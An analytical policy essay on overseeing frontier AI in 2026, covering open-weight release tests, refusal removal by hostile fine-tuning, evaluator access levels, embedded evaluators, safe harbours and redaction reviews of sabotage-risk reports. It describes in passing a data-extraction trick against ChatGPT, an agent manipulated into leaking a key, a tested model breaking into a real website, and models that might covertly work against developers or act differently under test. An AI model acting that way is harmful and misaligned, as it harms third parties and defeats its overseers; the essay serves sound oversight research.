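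The lag gives defenders some time to prepare before others can use the same capabilities without safeguards. AISI cautions that its estimate can't predict how soon open models will match the large jump closed models made in April 2026. The estimate also covers only cyber capabilities. Six months may be enough to patch a lot of software, but it is very little time to develop and distribute a vaccine.

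### Training a model for the worst case

Developers of open models often tested safety by counting how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that this measures the released version, which an attacker will modify. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the researchers simulated this attack. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and, separately, at cyberattacks. OpenAI kept these versions private and published only an outline of the training.

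OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. After the hostile training, gpt-oss scored a point above o3 on one of four internal biology tests and below it on the other three. On four more tests, run with SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points more than DeepSeek's open model R1. The cyber training barely helped. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

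The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI combined a capability ceiling with a marginal test. For the ceiling, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train the model to the High capability level, and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that an attacker could not. For the marginal test, it asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Testers found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the tests.

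The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't put those models through the same hostile training. But an attacker with better data or software might have made gpt-oss more capable than OpenAI did. OpenAI also ran most of the tests, set the threshold and made the decision. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough money can repeat the experiment, but by then it is too late to change the decision. An overseer should ask for an outside team to run or supervise the hostile training before release, and for the developer to say in advance which scores would stop the release.

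### Removing dangerous material from training data

The closest equivalent to redacting a model is keeping dangerous material out of its training data. OpenAI did this only partially for gpt-oss, cutting several sets of biology-related text roughly in half, and it made no clear difference to the model's biology scores.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biothreat vocabulary, about 8% of all documents. A milder version used a second model to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

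To measure dangerous knowledge safely, the researchers asked the models about related but harmless biology. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder question format, but matched an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The models still resisted learning it, whereas several hundred steps or fewer can undo earlier protections. Further training on harmless text, of the kind a business might do, quickly weakened a rival safeguard, but the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge.

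The protection fails if someone supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model used it well. Adding another safeguard reduced this, but no combination they tried withstood hostile training and supplied text together. They add that a person who can find the passage could read it without the model. That is reassuring for a simple fact, but less so if a capable model could combine many passages into a plan.

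They also accept that 10,000 steps is not very much training. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps could cheaply run more. Good training material may be the greater obstacle, since the harmless question-and-text collection they used cost more than $200,000 to make. They released their models so others could test them, but withheld the documents they had filtered out, which would have given an attacker a convenient collection.

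The result may not carry over to the largest models, which might infer some of the missing facts. Filtering also seems to suit precise scientific knowledge better than general behaviour such as writing abuse. It would probably be harder to apply to cyberattacks, because the skills involved overlap so much with ordinary programming. In its 2026 analysis, AISI still describes refusal training as often easy to reverse, and concludes that no current approach guarantees the safety of open weights.

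### What governments did in 2026

The United States has largely left the decision to developers. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by October 2026 the government had issued no blanket ban on Chinese open models. It also hadn't added their makers to its main trade blacklist for allegedly copying American models' abilities by training on those models' answers, although Z.ai had been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons. Officials relied on narrower measures such as bans on government purchases. By early August, more than 270 organisations had signed the technology companies' July letter against "premature restrictions", EconoTimes reported. Anthropic, which hadn't signed, also opposed a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE.

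A ban on releasing model weights would face legal and practical difficulties. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and that any licensing system should protect free expression either way. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. An American ban also wouldn't bind the Chinese companies that make most of the strongest open models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for the government to make safer American open models a national priority instead.

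The EU AI Act exempts open models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, but this won't retrieve copies already downloaded. The Act presumes systemic risk above a threshold of training compute, which may miss open models with dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that several leading open models released up to January 2026, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations to train, about half the Act's threshold and about a twentieth of California's. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, but it must first notice the danger, preferably before the weights are released.

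In a July speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. Z.ai, a Chinese company, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 on its own initiative when it announced the model on 14 August. It explained that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed more protection, and it published the weights two weeks later. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said this was the first case they knew of in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

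### Between closure and full release

A developer has several choices besides publishing the weights immediately or never publishing them. The objections below are inferences from the positions each side has taken.

| Choice | What overseers get | What an open-source advocate would still object to | What a biosecurity group would still object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full closure | Answers from the model, on the company's terms | The company decides who may study or build on the model | Thieves could take the weights, and the safeguards may be weak |
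| Hosted research access | Experiments on the model's internals, run on controlled computers | A gatekeeper can refuse critics, and nobody can build on the model | A researcher could misuse the model or leak what it produces |
| A smaller model | Full inspection of the smaller model | Findings may not apply to the model people actually use | Small models keep improving, and nobody can recall them |
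| Staged release | Early access for a few, then for everyone | Chosen partners get a head start, and the last stage may never come | The last stage is as irreversible as immediate release |
| An older model, after a set delay | Full inspection, but late | Critics and small companies need the current model | Defences against a new pathogen may take longer than the delay |
| Full release | Everything the weights can reveal, at once | The training data may still be secret | Nobody can undo a mistake |

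Staged release is useful only if the results of one stage can stop the next. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training comes with the weights, since someone running a private copy can leave out the screening and monitoring. Two weeks might be enough to fix a particular fault, but it is too short for outsiders to repeat a test like OpenAI's and debate the results. A better schedule would set the tests, and the scores that would stop the release, in advance, and begin the wait for the final stage only after an outside team had finished testing.

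A set delay before release can make the marginal risk very small. If open models keep trailing closed ones by about four months, a closed model whose weights are released a year after its debut would be about eight months behind the best open models, and few attackers or customers would want it. It would still be valuable to academics who want to check the developer's original safety claims, because they could test the same model the developer described. Delayed release could satisfy much of the demand for replication, though it would do little for people who want to compete with the largest companies. This assumes that other developers keep releasing weights. If they stopped, the year-old model might be the strongest open model available, so the developer should repeat the worst-case test just before release rather than rely on the date.

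A model's small size also offers only temporary protection. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the performance of the leading models within a year. A rule that exempted small models would have to set its limit by tested ability and use parameter count as a rough guide at most.

The case for full release is strong if a model stays below the ceiling after hostile training and adds little to what people can already download, particularly if its developer has filtered the training data. If a model crosses the ceiling in biology, delaying release by months wouldn't give the public time to prepare, so hosted access is the best compromise. It can let an outside team examine the model's internals and repeat the developer's tests without taking a copy. Open-source advocates would still lose the freedom to modify and share the model, which no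 form of hosting can restore. The objection about gatekeepers is easier to answer, because someone other than the developer could choose which researchers get access.

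## Choosing who may see what is not published

When an overseer has good reason to withhold information from the public, a few vetted outsiders should usually still see it, as in the hypothetical example of a new technique. So far, developers have chosen nearly all of these outsiders.

| Recipient | Who decides on access | What they can see | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Usually the company, under a voluntary agreement | Unreleased models, alongside classified intelligence | Problems the company doesn't mention |
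| Contracted evaluator | The company | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | Most of the training process and the company's habits |
| Embedded evaluator | The company | Internal tools, records and staff, within an agreed scope | Anything outside the scope |
| Vetted researcher | A public authority | Specified data for one project | Anything they didn't know to ask for |
| Independent researcher with no contract | Nobody, though the company can close their account | Released products and open weights | Unreleased models and most internal evidence |

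OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it was one of the first companies to enter voluntary agreements with government institutes. Government staff can hold the security clearances needed to see classified evidence about weapons. But their superiors can silence them, as when officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

European officials depend less on a company's consent. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a provider that refuses.

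A contract can also give an evaluator extensive access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, as well as non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

### What an evaluator misses from outside

Many outside evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers, which is called black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that this isn't enough, because an auditor has to guess which inputs will make the model fail and can try only a tiny fraction of them. With white-box access, meaning access to the weights and the calculations inside the model, she can use those calculations to search for a failure directly. She can also retrain the model briefly to find out whether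 its refusals conceal a dangerous skill. Casper and colleagues also call for "outside-the-box" access to things like training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

A model that passes every test query may still misbehave many times in use. If evaluators give a model 1,000 tasks and it never misbehaves, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about three tasks in a thousand (the usual shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials). If the company's staff then run a million such tasks, up to about 3,000 incidents would be consistent with the test result. Even that limit holds only if the test tasks resemble the real ones and the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

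Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so Apollo argues that final testing couldn't have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff run a model. Apollo had an interest in the paper's conclusion because it was then preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

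*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. Casper co-wrote it, so it isn't an independent endorsement of his earlier paper.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
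| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: all the internals, plus retraining | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Black-box access can even include querying a version of the model without refusals, as SecureBio did with the railfree variant of GPT-5.6 Sol.

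The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels match three standards in the Code, with "best practice" corresponding to AL1, the lowest level, and "the state of the art" to AL2. On that reading, a company could claim best practice while telling its evaluator very little.

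Evaluators with too little access or time may miss a dangerous ability, or overstate one because they had no chance to rerun a faulty test. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest period in the paper's scheme is more than 20 working days. Overstated danger should particularly worry open-source advocates, because it could lead a developer to withhold weights it could safely release.

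An auditor with full access to a model still can't tell whether the company is honest about everything else. Brundage and colleagues grade whole audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1, which they described in January 2026 as the peak of current practice, relies heavily on information from the company and mostly covers a particular system. In an AAL-2 audit, their near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more non-public information and examines the company as a whole. The auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Readers of any current audit therefore have to accept some chance that a determined company fooled the auditor.

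Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days, as companies change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions stop being true.

### Who got inside in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman of OpenAI responded with a similar promise. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the accord includes working with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

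By late November the two companies had announced these arrangements, among others. Alignment here means whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Models, safety practices and risk management | Six staff, with company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use |
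| Anthropic | Accenture, a consulting firm | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Comparable to an employee's, with many details unsettled in September |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks | Saved versions of the model and records from that run |
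| OpenAI | Transluce, a non-profit research lab | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| OpenAI | Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI, who report mainly to its own researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to the original promise. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk. METR will publish its own assessments, which Anthropic can't veto but can redact in part.

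OpenAI offered Transluce less access, which Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

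Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

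Even so, the pilots go further than METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The investigators spent six days on site and covered events between 26 June and 13 July, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They did not cover earlier episodes in training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

Narrow access is defensible. Charnock and colleagues recommend limiting evaluators to what they need for their role, and a company's Slack holds trade secrets and private conversations that have nothing to do with safety. But a narrow scope works best when the company already knows where its problems are. Von Arx values interviews because employees tell evaluators about things the evaluators have overlooked. As a compromise, a company could let evaluators search messages on safety topics under supervision, and let any employee approach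 them without first telling management.

### Who chose the evaluators

The companies chose who could see the unpublished information. Anthropic invited METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and in October was in early talks with Hugging Face and several other organisations. OpenAI selected its four organisations. Neither company has named a civil-rights group among those it chose. Companies also choose their own auditors under the White House Accord. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

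The companies' choices of evaluators make sense for the questions they asked. A civil-liberties lawyer would struggle to find hidden sabotage in the records of a training run, and Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Leaving out rights groups is more serious when companies choose the questions. OpenAI's pilots all concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Brundage and colleagues think audits across the field should also cover unintended errors that hurt people, the theft of users' data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A rights group would probably have asked the companies to examine some of these, along with discrimination and government surveillance.

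Including a rights group in a virology test would do little for the group or the evaluators. Giving the group a say in what the evaluators investigate would help much more, and wouldn't require it to see anything hazardous. If the group later wanted to check a dangerous finding, it could nominate a cleared representative.

The law could also take the choice away from companies. In the EU, the Commission can do this by appointing its own experts. Elsewhere, a regulator could keep a list of accredited auditors and assign one to each developer. Brundage and colleagues want accreditation without assignment, along with waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and whose standards the government would approve.

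### Researchers whom a public authority vets

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, shows how a researcher can get confidential data without the company choosing her. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40:

1. The researcher applies to a national regulator with a research plan, the data she needs, her sources of funding and her security arrangements. She must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests, and the project must study systemic risks in the EU or how well platforms reduce them.
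2. The regulator in the country where the platform is based checks the application. It has 80 working days, or about four months, to decide whether to request the data.
3. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would create a significant security weakness or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative.
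4. The regulator decides, again within 15 days. The researcher gets the data under conditions that can include working in a secure environment, and must publish her results free of charge.

A platform can therefore raise a trade-secret objection, but it can't make the final decision on it. Under a rule like this, Idaho's officials would have had to propose another way for a researcher to study their benefits formula. Under the DSA's preamble, research organisations can include civil-society groups that do scientific research for a public-interest mission, so a rights group with a research arm could qualify.

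The procedure opened on 29 October 2025. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data already public on its platform, which a separate part of Article 40 covers. The fine is an encouraging sign for enforcement, but it is little evidence of how well the procedure handles confidential material.

The DSA covers frontier AI only when a model is part of a very large platform or search engine. A researcher could perhaps request data on how X's chatbot, Grok, affects what people see on X. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, enough for the Commission to designate it. The law would mostly not cover test results for an unreleased model.

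A similar procedure for frontier developers would give academics and rights groups much of the independence they want. It would need stricter security for hazardous biology and a faster timetable, since a model may no longer be at the frontier after four months. It would work poorly for unknown problems, because applicants have to describe the data they want. Embedded evaluators could help by publishing a catalogue of the kinds of records a company keeps.

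### Safe harbour for researchers with no contract

Anyone can test a released model through an ordinary account, but testing often means trying to make the model do what the company's terms forbid, and the company could respond by closing the account or suing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies offer a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account closures, for researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. For the technical safe harbour, either universities or other independent bodies would help decide who qualifies, or the company would offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

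Rights groups know this problem from earlier research. The American Civil Liberties Union represented academics who wanted to create fake accounts on job sites to test for discrimination and feared prosecution for breaking the sites' terms. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge held that merely violating such terms wouldn't be a crime under the main US anti-hacking statute. Companies could still close accounts or sue for breach of contract, which are the risks a safe harbour would cover.

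A researcher who finds a fault also needs somewhere to send it. In 2023 a team found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever could make it print parts of its training data, including personal information. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose a system for such cases:

- Researchers would use a standard report that identifies the affected system and explains how to reproduce the flaw, what harm it could cause and who might suffer it.
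- Developers would run disclosure programmes with safe harbours that cover a broad range of flaws, including ones that are not conventional security holes.
- A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone who needs it, since a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

This scheme should appeal to both sides. A biosecurity group can report a working jailbreak privately, and a rights group can report a discriminatory pattern without asking permission to look for one. If a company ignores a report, the researcher still has a dated record of the warning.

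Adoption of safe harbours has been patchy. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety researchers from the ban on circumventing digital locks, largely because it thought their difficulties came from companies' terms rather than from the ban. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers but gives outside researchers no safe harbour. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug-reporting schemes, published a safe harbour template for AI testing that companies can adopt. Brundage and colleagues also support targeted safe harbours, but only for auditors who follow established best practices, because a blanket safe harbour could leave victims of careless testing with nobody to sue.

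Their caution seems right. OpenAI has disclosed that a test by the cybersecurity evaluator Irregular gave models internet access by mistake. The test's fictional target happened to share a name with a real website, and a model broke into that site. Irregular was a contracted specialist, and an amateur could do worse. A safe harbour should protect a researcher from the developer she is testing, without removing her responsibility to third parties.

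### When the overseer leaks

Each additional recipient makes a leak of hazardous information more likely. If each organisation had a hypothetical 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, independent of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five organisations and 33% with twenty. This is a good reason to give each evaluator only the material it needs to answer its question.

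In a February post, METR (2026) describes its confidentiality policy, which has six levels. Staff refer to each unreleased model by a codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating the model can see its answers. The policy also warns staff about subtle slips, such as betting on prediction markets about matters they may have inside knowledge of, or confirming that METR does *not* have access to something.

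METR (2026) disclosed in August that it still had two security incidents within three months of that post. In March a researcher built an application with AI help and put it on the internet behind a login check, which failed without warning. An attacker got an agent in the application to reveal a key to METR's account for public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The account had no spending limit because the models' developer had given METR the credits for free.

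In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. During the same period, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer could have exposed unpublished evaluation data, including some data from sensitive models, which METR had put in the wrong database. The attackers tried that part of the site, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. An independent security researcher found it and reported it to METR, which paid a reward. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public applications from its internal systems.

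No sensitive information appears to have leaked, partly because of METR's internal barriers. The researcher in the March incident had no access to sensitive models, so the stolen key didn't give access to them either. The May incident is more worrying, because a single filing mistake put sensitive material on the wrong side of an internal barrier. METR also works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a serious breach at METR could expose both at once. A small rights group or university laboratory probably couldn't easily afford this level of security. Such groups would do better to access hazardous files in a secure room run by someone else than to keep copies on their own computers.

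Charnock and colleagues also warn that an evaluator who reviews several companies could unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another. This risk is mainly commercial, and waiting periods between assignments could reduce it.

### Dependence on the company

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for the embedded work and accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies. But it does accept free access and credits from companies, and the March theft shows how much those can be worth. An evaluator that lost them would find it much harder to do its job, even if it could still pay its staff.

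The newsletter writer SE Gyges goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), which argues that METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that a financial auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the company being audited would usually have a conflict of interest.

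Gyges is right about authority, because a voluntary arrangement lasts only as long as the company wants it to. The charge that METR can't act independently is weaker. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. A captured evaluator might not have disclosed this. But one candid report doesn't show how METR would act if candour put its access at risk. A law that required access and let a regulator assign the evaluator would remove much of that pressure, but the friendships would remain.

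Commercial partners raise sharper questions about independence. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when customers trust the technology. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Both firms may do excellent technical work, but a public-interest overseer should count them as suppliers until the public knows who pays them, what else they sell to the developer and whether they can publish an unwelcome result.

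### The OpenAI dismissals

Embedded evaluators need employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reported both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

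The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still send it a file he shouldn't share, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who embarrass it. The published accounts don't include enough of the messages or the policy for outsiders to settle this. Whoever is right, anyone at OpenAI who considers telling an evaluator about a problem now has reason to wonder whether they could be fired for it, and the list of pre-approved contacts in the November pilot makes an unplanned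 conversation stand out more.

California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. A legislature could extend the protection to reports made to accredited evaluators. Until then, a company such as OpenAI could state in writing, in each access agreement, what employees may tell the evaluator, and promise not to punish anyone for a disclosure within those rules. It could still discipline someone who handed over trade secrets unrelated to safety, but employees with safety concerns would know beforehand which conversations were protected.

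## Writing the public version and checking the redactions

The public learns only what an evaluator is allowed to publish, however much the evaluator sees inside a company. Since October 2025, METR has published work on Anthropic under several agreements, some of which let readers check far more than others. METR's role under some was to comment on what Anthropic had cut from its own reports, while under others Anthropic could cut material from METR's reports.

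### Checking a company's own redactions

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic drafted a report on "sabotage risk", the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It gave a small team at METR the full draft and an edited version with the planned redactions. It asked the team to comment publicly on the argument and on the redactions, without revealing anything confidential. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses the redactions by four criteria:

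1. Scope: what kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
2. Justification: does the reviewer agree with the reasons the company gave in public?
3. Balance: do the removals weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency?
4. Materiality: does any removed passage bear on a point where the reviewer disagrees with the company?

The redactions were fairly small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data, trains its models and changes them between generations, as well as the state of its internal research. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to prevent misuse or protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that each one fit at least one of these reasons, but the harm it described was that disclosure would plausibly benefit competitors, so most of the redactions were probably commercial.

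Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred in the text. METR confirmed this, which assures readers that Anthropic made no hidden cuts elsewhere.

METR considered only one group of redactions significant, those hiding the evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model and that Opus 4.1 was similar to Opus 4. It recommended that Anthropic summarise this evidence. Readers of the final report learned that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", which measures how much computing would have been needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. They didn't get the figure, but they knew what kind of evidence it was and who had seen it. METR had not been able to verify the estimate directly.

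The review also changed what Anthropic published. METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions and later published the list without the answers. One assumption was that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look better than it was. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. METR also wanted to compare the company's answers with what employees believed, but it had completed only one interview before publishing.

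An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. At least eleven of the original issues were therefore left out, in many cases because Anthropic had fixed them. Readers got a better report, but they saw less of what the company would have published without a reviewer. Reviewers can easily show readers this difference by publishing both counts, as METR did in a footnote.

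Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement. It made no changes. METR understood that the review was meant to prevent leaks and not to approve METR's conclusions, but this understanding was informal.

In March 2026 METR published two reviews of Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, because the report had changed between 11 February and 3 March. The February review covered the report as METR first received it, and for that review METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. METR told readers to rely on the February review and explained in an appendix how the two reviews differed. It also promised another review if changes in the updated public version materially affected its opinions. Without a record like this, a company could get one draft endorsed and then publish a different one.

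A reviewer who looks only at redactions can miss evidence that the company never put in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That part had no redactions, but it relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out. The omitted evidence mattered because METR (2026) found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and the survey was one of the weak points. California's SB 53 likewise requires companies to explain redactions but not omissions.

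### Silent exits and small removals

For its report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

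This gave METR more editorial independence than its earlier agreements had. But METR acknowledged that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave silently before it approved information for release. Suppose six companies joined a project on these terms and the two with the weakest monitoring left. Readers would see a report on the other four and might take it as a fair picture of the industry. Publishing the number of companies that started would show that two had left without naming them, although it could still make some companies reluctant to join.

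METR also published a redaction summary, a statement of whether a company removed material and whether the conclusions depend on it. According to the summary, METR had no redacted information that was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR decided what counted as important and called this a subjective judgement. Companies had removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, but METR didn't think these removals needed a note.

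METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, which is reasonable. Its efforts to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies are harder to justify. A legislator deciding which companies need closer supervision would want those comparisons, and publishing them would mostly threaten the companies' reputations.

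Several redactions can matter together even if none matters alone. Suppose the odds that a company's monitoring is inadequate start at 1 to 20, and ten independent pieces of evidence each raise those odds by 30%. One piece would barely change the probability, but all ten would multiply the odds by about 14, raising the probability from about 5% to about 41%. An evaluator who judged the importance of each piece separately could approve all ten redactions and still write an honest but misleading redaction summary. It would be better to ask whether the conclusion would look different to a reader who had all the evidence.

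### More access, more redactions

Anthropic's control over METR's text varied a lot even within the autumn of 2026. In September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could review and edit that summary. METR signed off on the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR disclosed this arrangement at the top of its own post, but readers couldn't tell which sentences Anthropic had changed.

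In October, three METR staff disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers made some small changes after the company's feedback but didn't change any conclusions.

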